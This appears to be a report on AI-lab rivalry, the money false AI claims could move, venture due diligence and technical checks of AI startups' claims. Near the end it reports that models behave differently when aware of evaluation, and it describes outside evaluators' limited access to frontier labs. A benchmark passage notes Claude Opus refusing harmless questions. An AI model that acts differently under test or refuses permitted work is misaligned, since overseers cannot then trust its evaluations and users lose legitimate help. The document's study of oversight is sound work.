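OpenAI was also reacting to its own numbers. Visits to ChatGPT had fallen in November, the second monthly drop of the year, while the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta and Thinking Machines. Altman later told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared (Keegan, *Altman*). A true claim can therefore cause an overreaction, which in this case delayed OpenAI's work on agents and on products meant to make money.

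### Mythos and Gemini 4 in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only selected companies access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Other customers couldn't test the model, so rivals could doubt this claim more easily than a claim about a released chatbot.

The following week OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for people who defend computer systems. *In the Wake of Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI Has a New Cybersecurity Model* describes the tone of the announcement as less catastrophic. By May 7, security tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting software bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). These results support Anthropic's claim about what AI could do, but suggest that the company's lead was brief.

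Semafor's *OpenAI launches cybersecuity model to rival Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) calls OpenAI's security program a response to Anthropic's. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had started giving trusted security teams special access in February and had committed $10 million in credits to them. Mythos probably influenced when OpenAI announced its models and how it described them more than whether it built them. Despite the competition, OpenAI took the same precaution as Anthropic and restricted access to its most permissive models.

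Google put OpenAI under pressure again that fall by releasing four Gemini 4 models in less than 50 days. It said one of them, Neon, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in nearly every area. Neon did lead, but by less than the announcement suggested. Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 points, Opus 59 and Sol 57, according to 凤凰网's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

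刘 (2026) reports in *谷歌六周连发三款大模型，压力给到OpenAI* that users were complaining on November 13 that OpenAI's next flagship model had still not appeared. OpenAI released it on November 17, 75 days after the last one, so the dates show no sign of a rush. Anthropic, under the same competitive pressure, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI said that its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, points out that OpenAI chose the conditions and that the two models cost the same per token, the unit of text they read and write. If the claim is true, either Astra used about a twentieth as many tokens or OpenAI ran Claude on unusually expensive settings. The comparison also left out nine tasks on which Claude had switched to a backup model.

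This favorable benchmark claim did not produce strong sales or persuade investors to overlook OpenAI's visible problems. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and it lacked buyers for about $9 billion of a $20 billion share sale. Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026), which relays these figures from the Wall Street Journal, links the revenue shortfall to a flat reception for GPT-6.2. Investors may also have worried about OpenAI's losses, since it expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year.

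### How much money could false claims move?

AI companies raised about $70 billion in 2025 in rounds too small to count as mega-deals, or 27% of their venture funding. If false claims attracted 10% of that money, the misdirected sum would be $7 billion, or 2.7% of all AI venture funding that year.

The $70 billion comes from investment data, but the 10% is an assumption, and probably a high one. Detected product fraud affects about 0.4% of startups that have raised at least $10 million, so 10% allows for 25 times as much fraud as has been detected, if startups that lie raise about as much as others. The calculation also assumes that these companies would have raised nothing if they had told the truth, but many would have raised a smaller amount.

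An exaggerated claim in one huge round could matter as much. The next table uses rounds of $20 billion, the amount OpenAI was seeking in November, and $100 billion, slightly less than it raised in early 2026. OpenAI's rounds are used only to choose realistic sizes, and there is no evidence that either depended on a false claim.

| Money raised | Assumed share due to inflated claims | Money moved |
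|---|---|---|
| $70 billion in smaller rounds | 0.4% | $0.3 billion |
| $70 billion in smaller rounds | 10% | $7 billion |
| $70 billion in smaller rounds | 30% | $21 billion |
| One $20 billion round | 10% | $2 billion |
| One $20 billion round | 35% | $7 billion |
| One $100 billion round | 10% | $10 billion |

A claim that brought in 7% of a $100 billion round would raise $7 billion, as much as all the false claims in the 10% case for smaller rounds. Carefully checking one frontier developer could therefore be more useful than checking hundreds of startups, at least for anyone concerned about the race.

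These sums leave out companies that pay for AI from their profits. In early 2025, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $145 billion. If an inflated claim had led them to spend 5% more, that would have added about $7 billion without any investor buying shares.

### Faster, misdirected or much the same?

The best argument that overclaims speed up frontier work is that companies react to rivals before they can learn much. OpenAI declared its code red 13 days after Gemini 3 came out, and Altman expects one or two such emergencies a year. Outsiders might need much longer than that to expose a false claim about an internal model. In *The End of AI Exponentiation*, Kebande (2026) says every major release pushes rival labs to show greater ability, but offers no data on how they would respond to a false claim. The five cases show that true claims can cause alarm, so a convincing false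 one probably could too.

The case for misdirection looks stronger when the $7 billion is converted into chips and engineers, because a good laboratory could do a lot with them. If startups spent a third of the money on chips at $20,000 each, they would get about 117,000, more than twice as many as DeepSeek reportedly had. Another third would pay for about 7,800 years of engineers' work at an assumed $300,000 a year. For comparison, OpenAI had 3,200 employees in December 2025.

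But most startups rent models from frontier developers instead of training their own, and few of their engineers could easily get a job at a frontier laboratory. The diversion probably harms honest startups more than it slows OpenAI or Google.

On present evidence, false claims probably make little difference to frontier developers. Their rivals' real progress gives them enough reason to hurry, and they often planned their supposed responses before the claims were made. They also have reasons to spend that do not depend on any one competitor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, describe hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-center investment as a bet that computing power will remain important. Estrada (2026) reports that in January 2026 the finance chiefs of Meta and Microsoft attributed their record spending to demand, though they would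 have been unlikely to tell shareholders if fear of a competitor were the reason.

The evidence for this answer is incomplete because a company fooled by a bluff has little reason to admit it. Reactions to false claims are also less likely to become public, since a false claim may be discredited before outsiders notice them. The evidence that real products cause alarm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bluffs don't.

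### Evidence that could separate the answers

Altman's remark about o3-mini was useful because he gave a release date before R1 came out. Developers could give an independent researcher their planned release dates, testing schedules and chip budgets every month, under seal. The researcher could see which plans changed after a competitor's announcement. If plans changed as much after claims that later proved false as after true ones, overclaims would be speeding up the race. The testing schedules would also show whether developers saved time by skipping safety checks.

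Testing for misdirection would require different evidence. Researchers could compare startups that courts found had lied about their technology with honest startups that sought money in the same market. Payroll and cloud-computing records would show how many engineers and chips the dishonest companies used. The honest startups' later funding would show whether they lost funding because a competitor lied or would have struggled to raise it anyway.

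If false claims make little difference, developers' plans should stay the same until they have tested a rival's product. Internal messages from the first few days after a claim would be especially useful, because managers would have written them before anyone knew whether it was true.

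## How carefully do venture investors check what they fund?

False claims can misdirect money only if investors fail to catch them. Venture capital firms tend to see choosing companies as the most valuable part of their work. But the time they spend checking each company seems to depend on how busy they are and how many other investors want the same deal.

### What investors say they do

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms. For each investment, the average firm took 83 days to close the deal, called ten references and spent 118 hours on due diligence, which is about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

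| Investors | Hours of due diligence | Days to close | Rank the team first | Rank the product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 118 | 83 | 47% | 13% |
| Early-stage | 81 | 73 | 53% | 12% |
| Late-stage | 184 | 106 | 39% | 8% |
| Information technology | 76 | 59 | 50% | 12% |
| Healthcare | 120 | 98 | 32% | 34% |

Investors in information technology, the group closest to AI, spent the least time checking companies and were four times as likely to rank the team first as to rank the product first. Healthcare investors gave the two about equal weight. Judging the team makes sense when a startup has no customers and may still change its product, but a talented founder can overstate what the software does.

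Investors spend these hours on the market, competitors, accounts, contracts and legal position as well as the technology. In an early round, lawyers mainly check who owns the shares, whether key people have reasons to stay, and whether the company owns its inventions, so a startup could pass all these checks with software that doesn't work.

For each investment it makes, a typical venture firm considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of roughly a quarter of them, and starts formal due diligence on four or five. An inflated claim can therefore help a startup reach due diligence while an honest competitor with a less impressive figure is rejected after one meeting. If investors later discover the lie, they won't necessarily go back to the honest startup.

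In the survey, 44% of firms also said they often made investment decisions by gut feeling. Only 11% analyzed their past investments quantitatively, so the rest have little systematic evidence about which of their checks work.

The survey relies on investors' own accounts from 2015 and 2016, which may overstate how careful they were. Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, say its findings are out of date for the 2020s. They cite evidence that investors had cut back on reference calls and background checks, and that the share of venture deals requiring a formal legal opinion had fallen from about three-quarters to half in three years.

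### Following investors' phones

*Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024) estimates how long investors and startup employees spent together, using anonymous location data from about 80% of American smartphones.

The researchers assumed that a phone belonged to a venture firm's employee if it was near the firm's office on at least five working days in each of two months. If the phone later stayed within 200 meters of a startup's office for at least ten minutes, they counted a possible meeting. They also counted visits by startup employees to venture firms' offices. To reduce false matches, they excluded visits of more than five hours, investors who seemed to visit the same startup more than ten times in a month, and phones that appeared to belong to employees of more than five companies. They then added up the hours of possible meetings over the 18 months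 before each investment.

The sample contained about 22,000 American deals from January 2018 to January 2023. It included only lead investors, because other investors usually do little checking. It also left out investors who already owned shares, since they might have been visiting to monitor their earlier investment.

| Difference between deals | Difference in meeting hours |
|---|---|
| Deal volume in the startup's sector is one standard deviation higher, relative to the previous two years | 15% to 34% fewer |
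| Twice as many other investors meet the startup each month | 13% fewer |
| The investor has made twice as many recent deals per investment professional | 22% fewer |
| The two offices are twice as far apart | 35% fewer |

For example, if an investor would spend ten hours with a startup that two competitors were meeting each month, the estimate implies that the investor would spend about 7.6 hours if eight competitors were meeting it. But this result is less certain than the one about busy investors. When Fu and Taylor adjusted for how busy the investor was instead of for distance, the 13% reduction shrank to about 4% in the most detailed version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

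The typical meeting also became shorter in the second quarter of 2021, when the number of deals across the market jumped. Both trends reversed in the third quarter of 2022. Tiger Global, a hedge fund that closed nearly one startup deal a day in 2021, sometimes offered a term sheet within 48 hours. Because term sheets are mostly non-binding, it could still do some checks afterward.

Asset managers such as Tiger Global had less than a third as many recorded hours per deal as venture capital firms, although their median deal was about ten times as large. Investors with a better record of selling their companies or taking them public held longer meetings. Careful checks may have helped them succeed, or successful firms may work differently.

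### What the phones miss

Fu and Taylor found no meeting for 95% of the deals, so the estimates in the table come from only about 430 to 770 deals. Some investors do invest without visiting, but the data also miss phone calls, video calls, restaurant meetings, and meetings where phones were off or not running the right apps.

The median distance between the investor and the startup in those deals was 2.5 kilometers, compared with 707 kilometers in the full sample, so the results mainly describe investors funding nearby startups. In a crowded business district, someone who stops for ten minutes near a startup's office might also be there for another reason, such as lunch.

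The phone data also don't record what people did in a meeting. An engineer who tested a startup's software at home for a week would add no hours to the total, while a long, friendly chat at the startup's office would add several. If investors do less of everything when they are busy, meeting time is still a useful guide to their total effort, but if they replace visits with calls or software tests, it exaggerates the decline. Fu and Taylor compared deals made in the same month to account for the spread of video meetings during the pandemic, but they do not claim to have shown that competition or a heavy workload causes investors to check less.

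### Less checking, more scattered results

Fu and Taylor measured each deal's performance by dividing the rise in the startup's valuation before its next round by the amount invested. If investors put in $5 million and the valuation rose by $20 million, the result was 4. Deals with fewer meeting hours had more varied results, but in most versions of the analysis, meeting time had no significant relationship with average performance. In the others, deals with more meeting time did slightly worse.

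Their model offers an explanation. An investor who knows little puts too much money into some weak startups and too little into some strong ones. These errors balance out on average, but they make results less predictable:

*variance of results = 1 / (prior knowledge + knowledge from checks)*

The results here are in logarithms, and knowledge is measured as the precision of the investor's estimate. If both kinds of knowledge equal 1, the variance is 0.5. Doubling what the investor learns from checks reduces the variance to 0.33, and doubling it again reduces the variance to 0.2, so each further unit of knowledge from checks helps less.

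The errors reduce the value that investment creates, even though they balance out. In one of Fu and Taylor's examples, a fully informed investor would put $4 million into a startup and create $2 million of value beyond the cost. An investor who underestimates the startup puts in $2 million and creates only $1 million.

Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours of due diligence would recover value equal to 6% of the amount invested, though the estimate ranges from 2.5% to nearly 20% depending on the assumptions. At 6%, 118 extra hours on a $3 million deal would be worth $180,000, or about $1,525 an hour.

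The 6% figure comes from a comparison that does not adjust for the startup's industry, its stage or the month of the deal. With those adjustments, the relationship between meetings and scattered results is about half as strong. The calculation also assumes that the extra meetings caused the improvement, which the study cannot show.

Fu and Taylor mostly measure success by the price that the next investors paid, so a fraudulent startup would look like a good investment if those investors believed the same false claims as the earlier ones. This could easily happen, since the SEC frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied lasted more than two years on average.

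### Why skipping checks can pay

Checking takes time, and a founder with several offers may not wait. Suppose a fund can invest $10 million in a startup. If the founder's claim is true, the investment will be worth $20 million on average, and if it is false, the fund will lose the $10 million. Checking costs nothing and would always expose a false claim, but there is a 10% chance that another investor will take the deal during the check.

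| Chance that the claim is false | Average profit without checking | Average profit with checking | Checking pays if the risk of losing the deal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $9.9 million | $9.0 million | 0.4% |
| 5% | $9.0 million | $8.6 million | 5.3% |
| 30% | $4.0 million | $6.3 million | 43% |

The first row uses the rough rate of detected product fraud among startups that have raised at least $10 million. At that rate, even a 1% chance that checking will lose the deal is reason enough to skip the check. Checking is more worthwhile in practice than in the table, because checks also uncover honest mistakes and excessive prices, and a fund that loses one deal can invest in another.

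A few large successes pay for a venture fund's many failures. According to Aran and Packin, about 6% of venture investments typically produce at least 60% of the returns. A fund can lose no more than it invested in a fraud, but it could miss a hundredfold gain by hesitating over an honest startup. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, one fund run by the venture firm Sequoia lost $150 million on it. The same fund had gained about $7.5 billion on other companies, including some unrealized gains.

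Investors also compete to seem easy to work with. Asking founders about their vision builds a relationship, while asking for bank statements can look like distrust. Founders talk to one another, so an investor known as difficult may lose future deals too.

When several investors share a deal, each has a reason to leave the checking to someone else. Imagine that five investors each put $10 million into a startup, and that a $300,000 test has a 2% chance of saving them from losing it all. The test is worth $1 million to the group but only $200,000 to each investor, so none of them will pay for it alone.

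Some investors trust well-known investors instead of checking a company themselves. The venture investor Bill Gurley described this as using their reputation "as a proxy for due diligence". Relying on the reputation of Sequoia or Tiger Global would have been a mistake with FTX. Sequoia invested $214 million and said it had examined the company rigorously, and Tiger Global hired the consulting firm Bain before investing $38 million. Aran and Packin argue that the investors concentrated on the technology and the market and neglected fraud and governance, so more time on due diligence would have helped only if they had asked different questions.

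An investor may also expect others to pay more for the same shares later. Quaymark's investors bought a fifth of the company for $20 million because they believed its software completed 95 of every 100 declarations. If new investors believe the same claim a year later and value the company at $200 million before adding their own money, that stake is worth $40 million on paper. The first investors can show the gain to pension funds when they raise their next fund, and perhaps sell some shares, but a rigorous test of the software could wipe out the gain.

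Fund managers receive a share of the profits, and those who repeatedly make bad investments struggle to raise another fund. But both incentives reward good returns across the whole fund, which managers can achieve without catching every false claim.

### Who pays when investors don't check

Pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds may reasonably accept a few frauds in exchange for speed. Aran and Packin argue that these frauds also harm employees, customers and suppliers, whom nobody consulted. These people often assume a famous investor has examined a startup thoroughly. Aran and Packin cite an experiment by Shai Bernstein and colleagues in which startups with top-tier investors attracted more interest from job seekers.

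False claims can also misdirect talent through investors. An engineer who would doubt a founder's figures might still join the company because a respected firm invested, without knowing that the firm had relied on the same figures.

About $8 billion of FTX customers' money was initially missing. Administrators later recovered enough assets to plan repayments of up to $16.5 billion, but the bankruptcy cost about $200 million in fees in its first seven months. Some employees who had moved to work for FTX suddenly lost their jobs.

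Outsiders can rarely recover such losses from the investors. To win a claim that a venture firm aided a fraud, they generally have to prove that the firm knew about the fraud and substantially helped it, so proving careless checking is not enough. The institutions that supplied the money often can't sue over carelessness either, because their contracts with fund managers usually exclude liability for it.

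Aran and Packin propose official guidance on reasonable checks, a voluntary industry code, and independent audits for the largest or most sensitive deals. They reject a rigid checklist because a cryptocurrency exchange that holds customers' money needs much more scrutiny than a small software company.

Emily Strauss and Abraham Cable oppose making venture firms broadly liable for startups' misconduct. In *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that about 25% of the active venture firms in their sample faced at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025. Larger firms were more likely to be sued, and the number of cases rose and fell with venture activity rather than with scandals. They conclude that plaintiffs often pursue venture firms because the firms have money. Broad liability could therefore punish firms more for being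 large than for being careless, and discourage the risky investments that venture capital exists to make.

Even so, investors probably check less than would be best for society. Fu and Taylor point out that an investor who skips checks to beat a competitor gains a deal, but society gains nothing from one investor winning it instead of another.

Checking can also affect startups that never get the money. *The broader role of venture capital due diligence* (2025) studied about 2,000 applicants to a British seed fund that assigned reviewers at random, so luck partly determined which startups it examined closely. Among the startups it did not fund, those it examined closely grew faster over two years but were also more likely to close. The researchers found signs that founders had learned about useful website technology during the review. If closing early frees engineers for better projects,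 other companies get some of the benefit, and the investor has no reason to take that into account.

### How investors check AI companies now

Fu and Taylor's data end two months after the release of ChatGPT, and their results are hard to apply to the present boom. They measure a hot market by the number of deals, but in 2026 venture funding has soared while the number of deals has fallen. Investors may therefore have had fewer deals to examine while competing more fiercely for the best ones.

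Some early-stage investors are overwhelmed by the number of startups they see. Gradient, a venture firm that Google set up in 2017 to back AI startups, used to see about 100 companies a year that fit its strategy, but since ChatGPT it has seen 1,500 to 2,000 a year (Garfinkle, 2026, *The Google-backed AI investors nobody took seriously in 2017*). Spending one hour on each would take one person at least most of a working year.

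Gradient's two leaders, both engineers, now write code to test whether founders' products work. Phone-location data would miss this kind of check. However, this is the firm's own account, from an article about its new $220 million fund, and few investors have the skills to do the same.

Other investors are trying to save time with AI. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes a tool, built by a partner at the venture firm SMRK, that uses ten AI agents to verify founders' claims. It supposedly reduces hours of work to ten minutes. If so, investors would have less reason to skip routine checks in a competitive deal. But a tool that compares a pitch with documents and public records is more likely to detect an invented customer than to detect that people are doing the work a startup attributes to its software.

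Investors in very large first rounds may have no product to test, as with Safe Superintelligence. Gradient refuses to fund companies that want to build their own general-purpose AI models. One of its leaders, Darian Shirazi, is also wary of first rounds above $100 million and said he had never seen a startup succeed after raising more than about $10 million in its first round.

Established developers do have products, and a quick funding round does not prove that their investors were careless. A firm that has owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic for years may already know the company well. New investors have less excuse for not checking, because the cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to the size of the round. In a $20 billion round, checks that raised the value of the investment by 0.1% would be worth $20 million, enough to pay 66 engineers $300,000 each for a year. The developer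 would still have to let the engineers test the model.

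## What can technical due diligence establish about an AI claim?

Suppose Quaymark's founder, who now claims a 90% success rate, lets an investor's engineers examine the customs software. A full check has eight steps, and their order matters. For example, a test score means little until the engineers know that software rather than clerks produced it.

### Turning a pitch into something testable

The claim "Our AI handles customs declarations" is too vague to test. The engineers should first replace it with one that could be proved false, such as "The current version correctly completes at least 90% of our customers' declarations within ten minutes, without human help." Before testing, they and the founder should also agree on what counts as correct and how to score declarations that the software refuses to attempt.

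A Quaymark engineer should confirm the statement, because Debevoise warns that marketing teams often write about AI without fully knowing how the product works. The investor can then put the statement in the contract, because a specific figure is easier to prove false than a slogan.

### Who does the work, and whose model is it?

Next, the engineers look for hidden staff, who are easiest to find when they are suddenly overloaded. Suppose Quaymark's software still completes only 40% of declarations, and 20 clerks secretly do the rest at 12 an hour each. If the engineers submit 600 declarations at once, the software completes 240 and leaves 360 for the clerks, who finish 240 in the first hour and still have 120 to do. If the founder's claim were true, only 60 of the 600 would have needed a person.

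A backlog alone doesn't prove that people are involved, because software can also slow down under heavy load. The engineers should also submit work in the middle of the night and on public holidays in countries where the company has contractors. They can compare payroll records and contractors' invoices with the computing logs. They should use ordinary customer accounts, since Nate allegedly prioritized investors' orders. They should also read the raw logs instead of the founder's summary.

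The third step is to find out whose model the product uses. Bills from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will often show this. If Quaymark says it runs its own model, the engineers can block the software's connection to outside services and see whether it still works. Renting a model is normal, but the supplier could raise its prices or launch its own customs product, so an investor who thought the model was "proprietary" would have paid too much.

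### How many tasks are enough?

The engineers can now measure accuracy with a held-out test. The investor should choose the tasks, ideally declarations that importers filed after Quaymark last updated its software. How many the test needs depends on how small an exaggeration the investor wants to catch:

*tasks needed = [(1.645 × √(c(1 − c)) + 1.282 × √(t(1 − t))) / (c − t)]²*

Here *c* is the claimed success rate and *t* is the true one. The value 1.645 gives an honest founder a 5% chance of failing the test, and 1.282 gives the test a 90% chance of catching a founder whose software succeeds only at rate *t*. For a claim of 90% and a true rate of 80%, the sum in the top line is 1.006. Dividing by 0.1, the difference between the two rates, and squaring gives about 101.

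| True success rate, if the founder claims 90% | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 |
| 70% | 30 |
| 80% | 102 |
| 85% | 362 |
| 88% | 2,070 |

The formula relies on the bell curve, which is only a rough guide for very small tests, but an exact calculation is possible for 30 tasks. If the investor rejects the claim when the software gets 23 or fewer right, an honest founder will fail less than 3% of the time. Software with a true rate of 50% will fail more than 99.9% of the time. But software with a true rate of 80% will fail only 39% of the time, so a founder who exaggerates modestly will usually pass the test.

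A test of 100 tasks is practical. If an expert needs 15 minutes to mark each declaration, the marking takes 25 hours, about a third of the time that information technology investors reported spending on all due diligence for a deal.

The formula also treats each declaration as independent evidence. If the 100 declarations come from ten importers, with ten from each, software that misreads one importer's invoices may get all ten of that importer's declarations wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same importer, the test would be about as informative as 36 declarations from 36 different importers.

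### Why one try flatters a model

The fifth step is to repeat the test, because a system that answers correctly once may fail the next time or when someone rewords the question. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models each answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would succeed under stricter standards.

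| Model | One try | Same question right four times out of four | All four variants right four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest standard. Opus trailed Astra by less than 7 percentage points on one try and by 29 on the strictest standard. Part of that 29-point gap came from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions. Opus would have scored 67.4% on that standard if the researchers had counted refusals as correct, so the investor and founder should agree beforehand on how to score refusals.

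Repeating the same question lowered the scores much less than adding variants did. About half of the shortfall on the strictest standard came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. In one family of variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but hardly ever failed on the other three. A founder who happened to demonstrate one of those three would have given a misleading impression without cheating.

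For an investor, running 25 declarations four times each is therefore a poor substitute for running 100 different ones. It makes sense to run the 100 first, then repeat perhaps 20 of them to see how often the answers change.

The study probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in everyday work, because it includes only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. The consistency a product needs depends on the job. If each shipment needs four correct declarations and each declaration has an independent 95% chance of being right, about 19% of shipments will have at least one wrong declaration.

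The engineers should run all these tests at the settings that customers will get. Gemini 3.6 Flash met the strictest standard in 45% of families when it reasoned at length, but in only 8% when it answered without reasoning. A startup could demonstrate a model with long reasoning and then sell it with reasoning turned off, which costs less to run.

### Comparisons, costs and records

A startup's own work may contribute little to a good score. The sixth step is to give the same tasks to a cheap model that anyone can rent, with equally careful instructions and the same number of attempts. If Quaymark's software scores 90% and the cheap model scores 87%, Quaymark's work adds only three points.

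Detecting such a small difference requires a large test. With the same error limits as before, the investor would need to test each system on about 1,930 declarations if the two systems were given different ones, or about 470 if both were given the same declarations and their results differed on 5% of them.

The engineers then measure costs, including the labor of checking and correcting the output. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and needs 12 minutes to complete a declaration by hand, which costs $6. With the software, each declaration costs 50 cents in computing and $1.50 for three minutes of checking, plus $6 whenever the clerk has to redo it by hand. At a success rate of 90%, the average cost is $2.60. At 40%, it is $5.60, so customers save only 40 cents per declaration.

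Checkers also miss mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' study, an AI judge classified 40% of the failures it examined as near misses, such as a count that was off by one, though a second judge put the share at 32%. A busy clerk could easily overlook errors like these. The engineers could plant such errors in a batch of declarations and see how many the clerks catch.

The last step is to inspect training and computing records. A startup that claims to have trained a model like DeepSeek's V3 from scratch should be able to show bills or logs for about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Bills for $50,000 would suggest that it had retrained someone else's model. Training records can also show whether the test questions were in the training data, and how many versions the company tried before it published its best score.

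### Would these steps have caught the earlier cases?

| Case | Step most likely to expose a false claim | What a technical check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Looking for hidden staff | Little of importance |
| Reflection 70B | Running the released model on the investor's own test | Founder's stake in the data supplier |
| Joonko | Perhaps checking its claims about algorithms | Invented customers and forged bank records |
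| Builder.ai | Measuring human work, if reports of exaggerated performance are true | Inflated sales |

Nate's claim should have been the easiest to disprove. If its AI had completed 93% of purchases, the chance that people had to complete all of three randomly chosen orders would be about 1 in 2,900. An investor with access to the logs would therefore have needed only a few orders to reject the claim. That access would have been hard to get, because the founder allegedly hid the true figures even from his own employees. A founder may refuse to show logs to protect a legitimate secret, but the investor can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the founder still refuses, the investor should treat the figure as unverified and pay accordingly.

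Outsiders did catch Reflection 70B this way, within days and without asking for special access, because anyone could download the model.

Joonko's case is harder to detect through technical due diligence, because software that matched candidates to jobs well would have passed every technical step even if the company had no customers. To catch forged documents, an investor has to get statements directly from the bank and call customers on phone numbers found without the founder's help.

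Technical records can still help expose invented sales. If Quaymark claims $6 million a year from importers who really pay $600,000, its servers should have processed only about a tenth of the declarations that $6 million in sales would require. This check would work less well for Builder.ai, because its customers paid for custom apps, which can vary greatly in price and in the work they need.

### Claims that no test can settle

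An investor can't run a held-out test on a model that doesn't exist yet, but can check whether the developer has secured the chips it says it will need, whether its small experiments have improved as predicted, and how accurate its past forecasts were. These checks provide useful evidence but don't establish what the next model will do. There is even less to examine at companies without a product, such as Safe Superintelligence. The investor could pay such a company in stages, releasing each payment only when a model passes a test that both sides agreed on at the start.

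Systems that outperform the examiner pose a different problem. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people correctly answered 76% of the candidate questions on mathematics and rule-following, while the models correctly answered 98% of those in the final set. The two sets differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but people did worst on the logical deduction questions, which the models almost always solved.

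Writing a reliable answer key was difficult too. After removing questions that people found too hard, the researchers discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or other flaws. If 5% of the answers in an investor's key are wrong, a perfect system will score 95%.

Some tasks avoid this problem because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Software can verify a mathematical proof that no examiner could have written, and programmers can run code to see whether it works. No similar check exists for a prediction about a market ten years from now.

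Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of evaluation and oversight affected models' behavior. Tests that look like ordinary work are therefore more trustworthy than obvious tests, but engineers need permission to hide them among real orders.

### What outside evaluators of frontier developers can see

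A few organizations already have better access to frontier developers than most investors could expect. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Access of this kind can show that a developer has reached a sensible conclusion from poor evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on later tests of the model. An investor should likewise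 ask whether a claim is true and whether the company had good reason to make it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a brief review they carried out for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that in July there had been a low risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm by acting against its intentions. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

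Their reasoning suggests that investors can check a developer's pitch for contradictions with what it tells safety evaluators. A developer has a reason to emphasize what its models can't do when it wants to reassure evaluators, and what they can do when it wants to raise money.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

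This limit affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so even full access did not produce a clear answer. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

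In November, OpenAI started a separate program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and announced it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

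| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review, but removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | Extensive internal data | Main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request cuts |
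| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can report what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Readers will therefore at least know where evidence is missing.

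### Could investors rely on this work, and who would pay?

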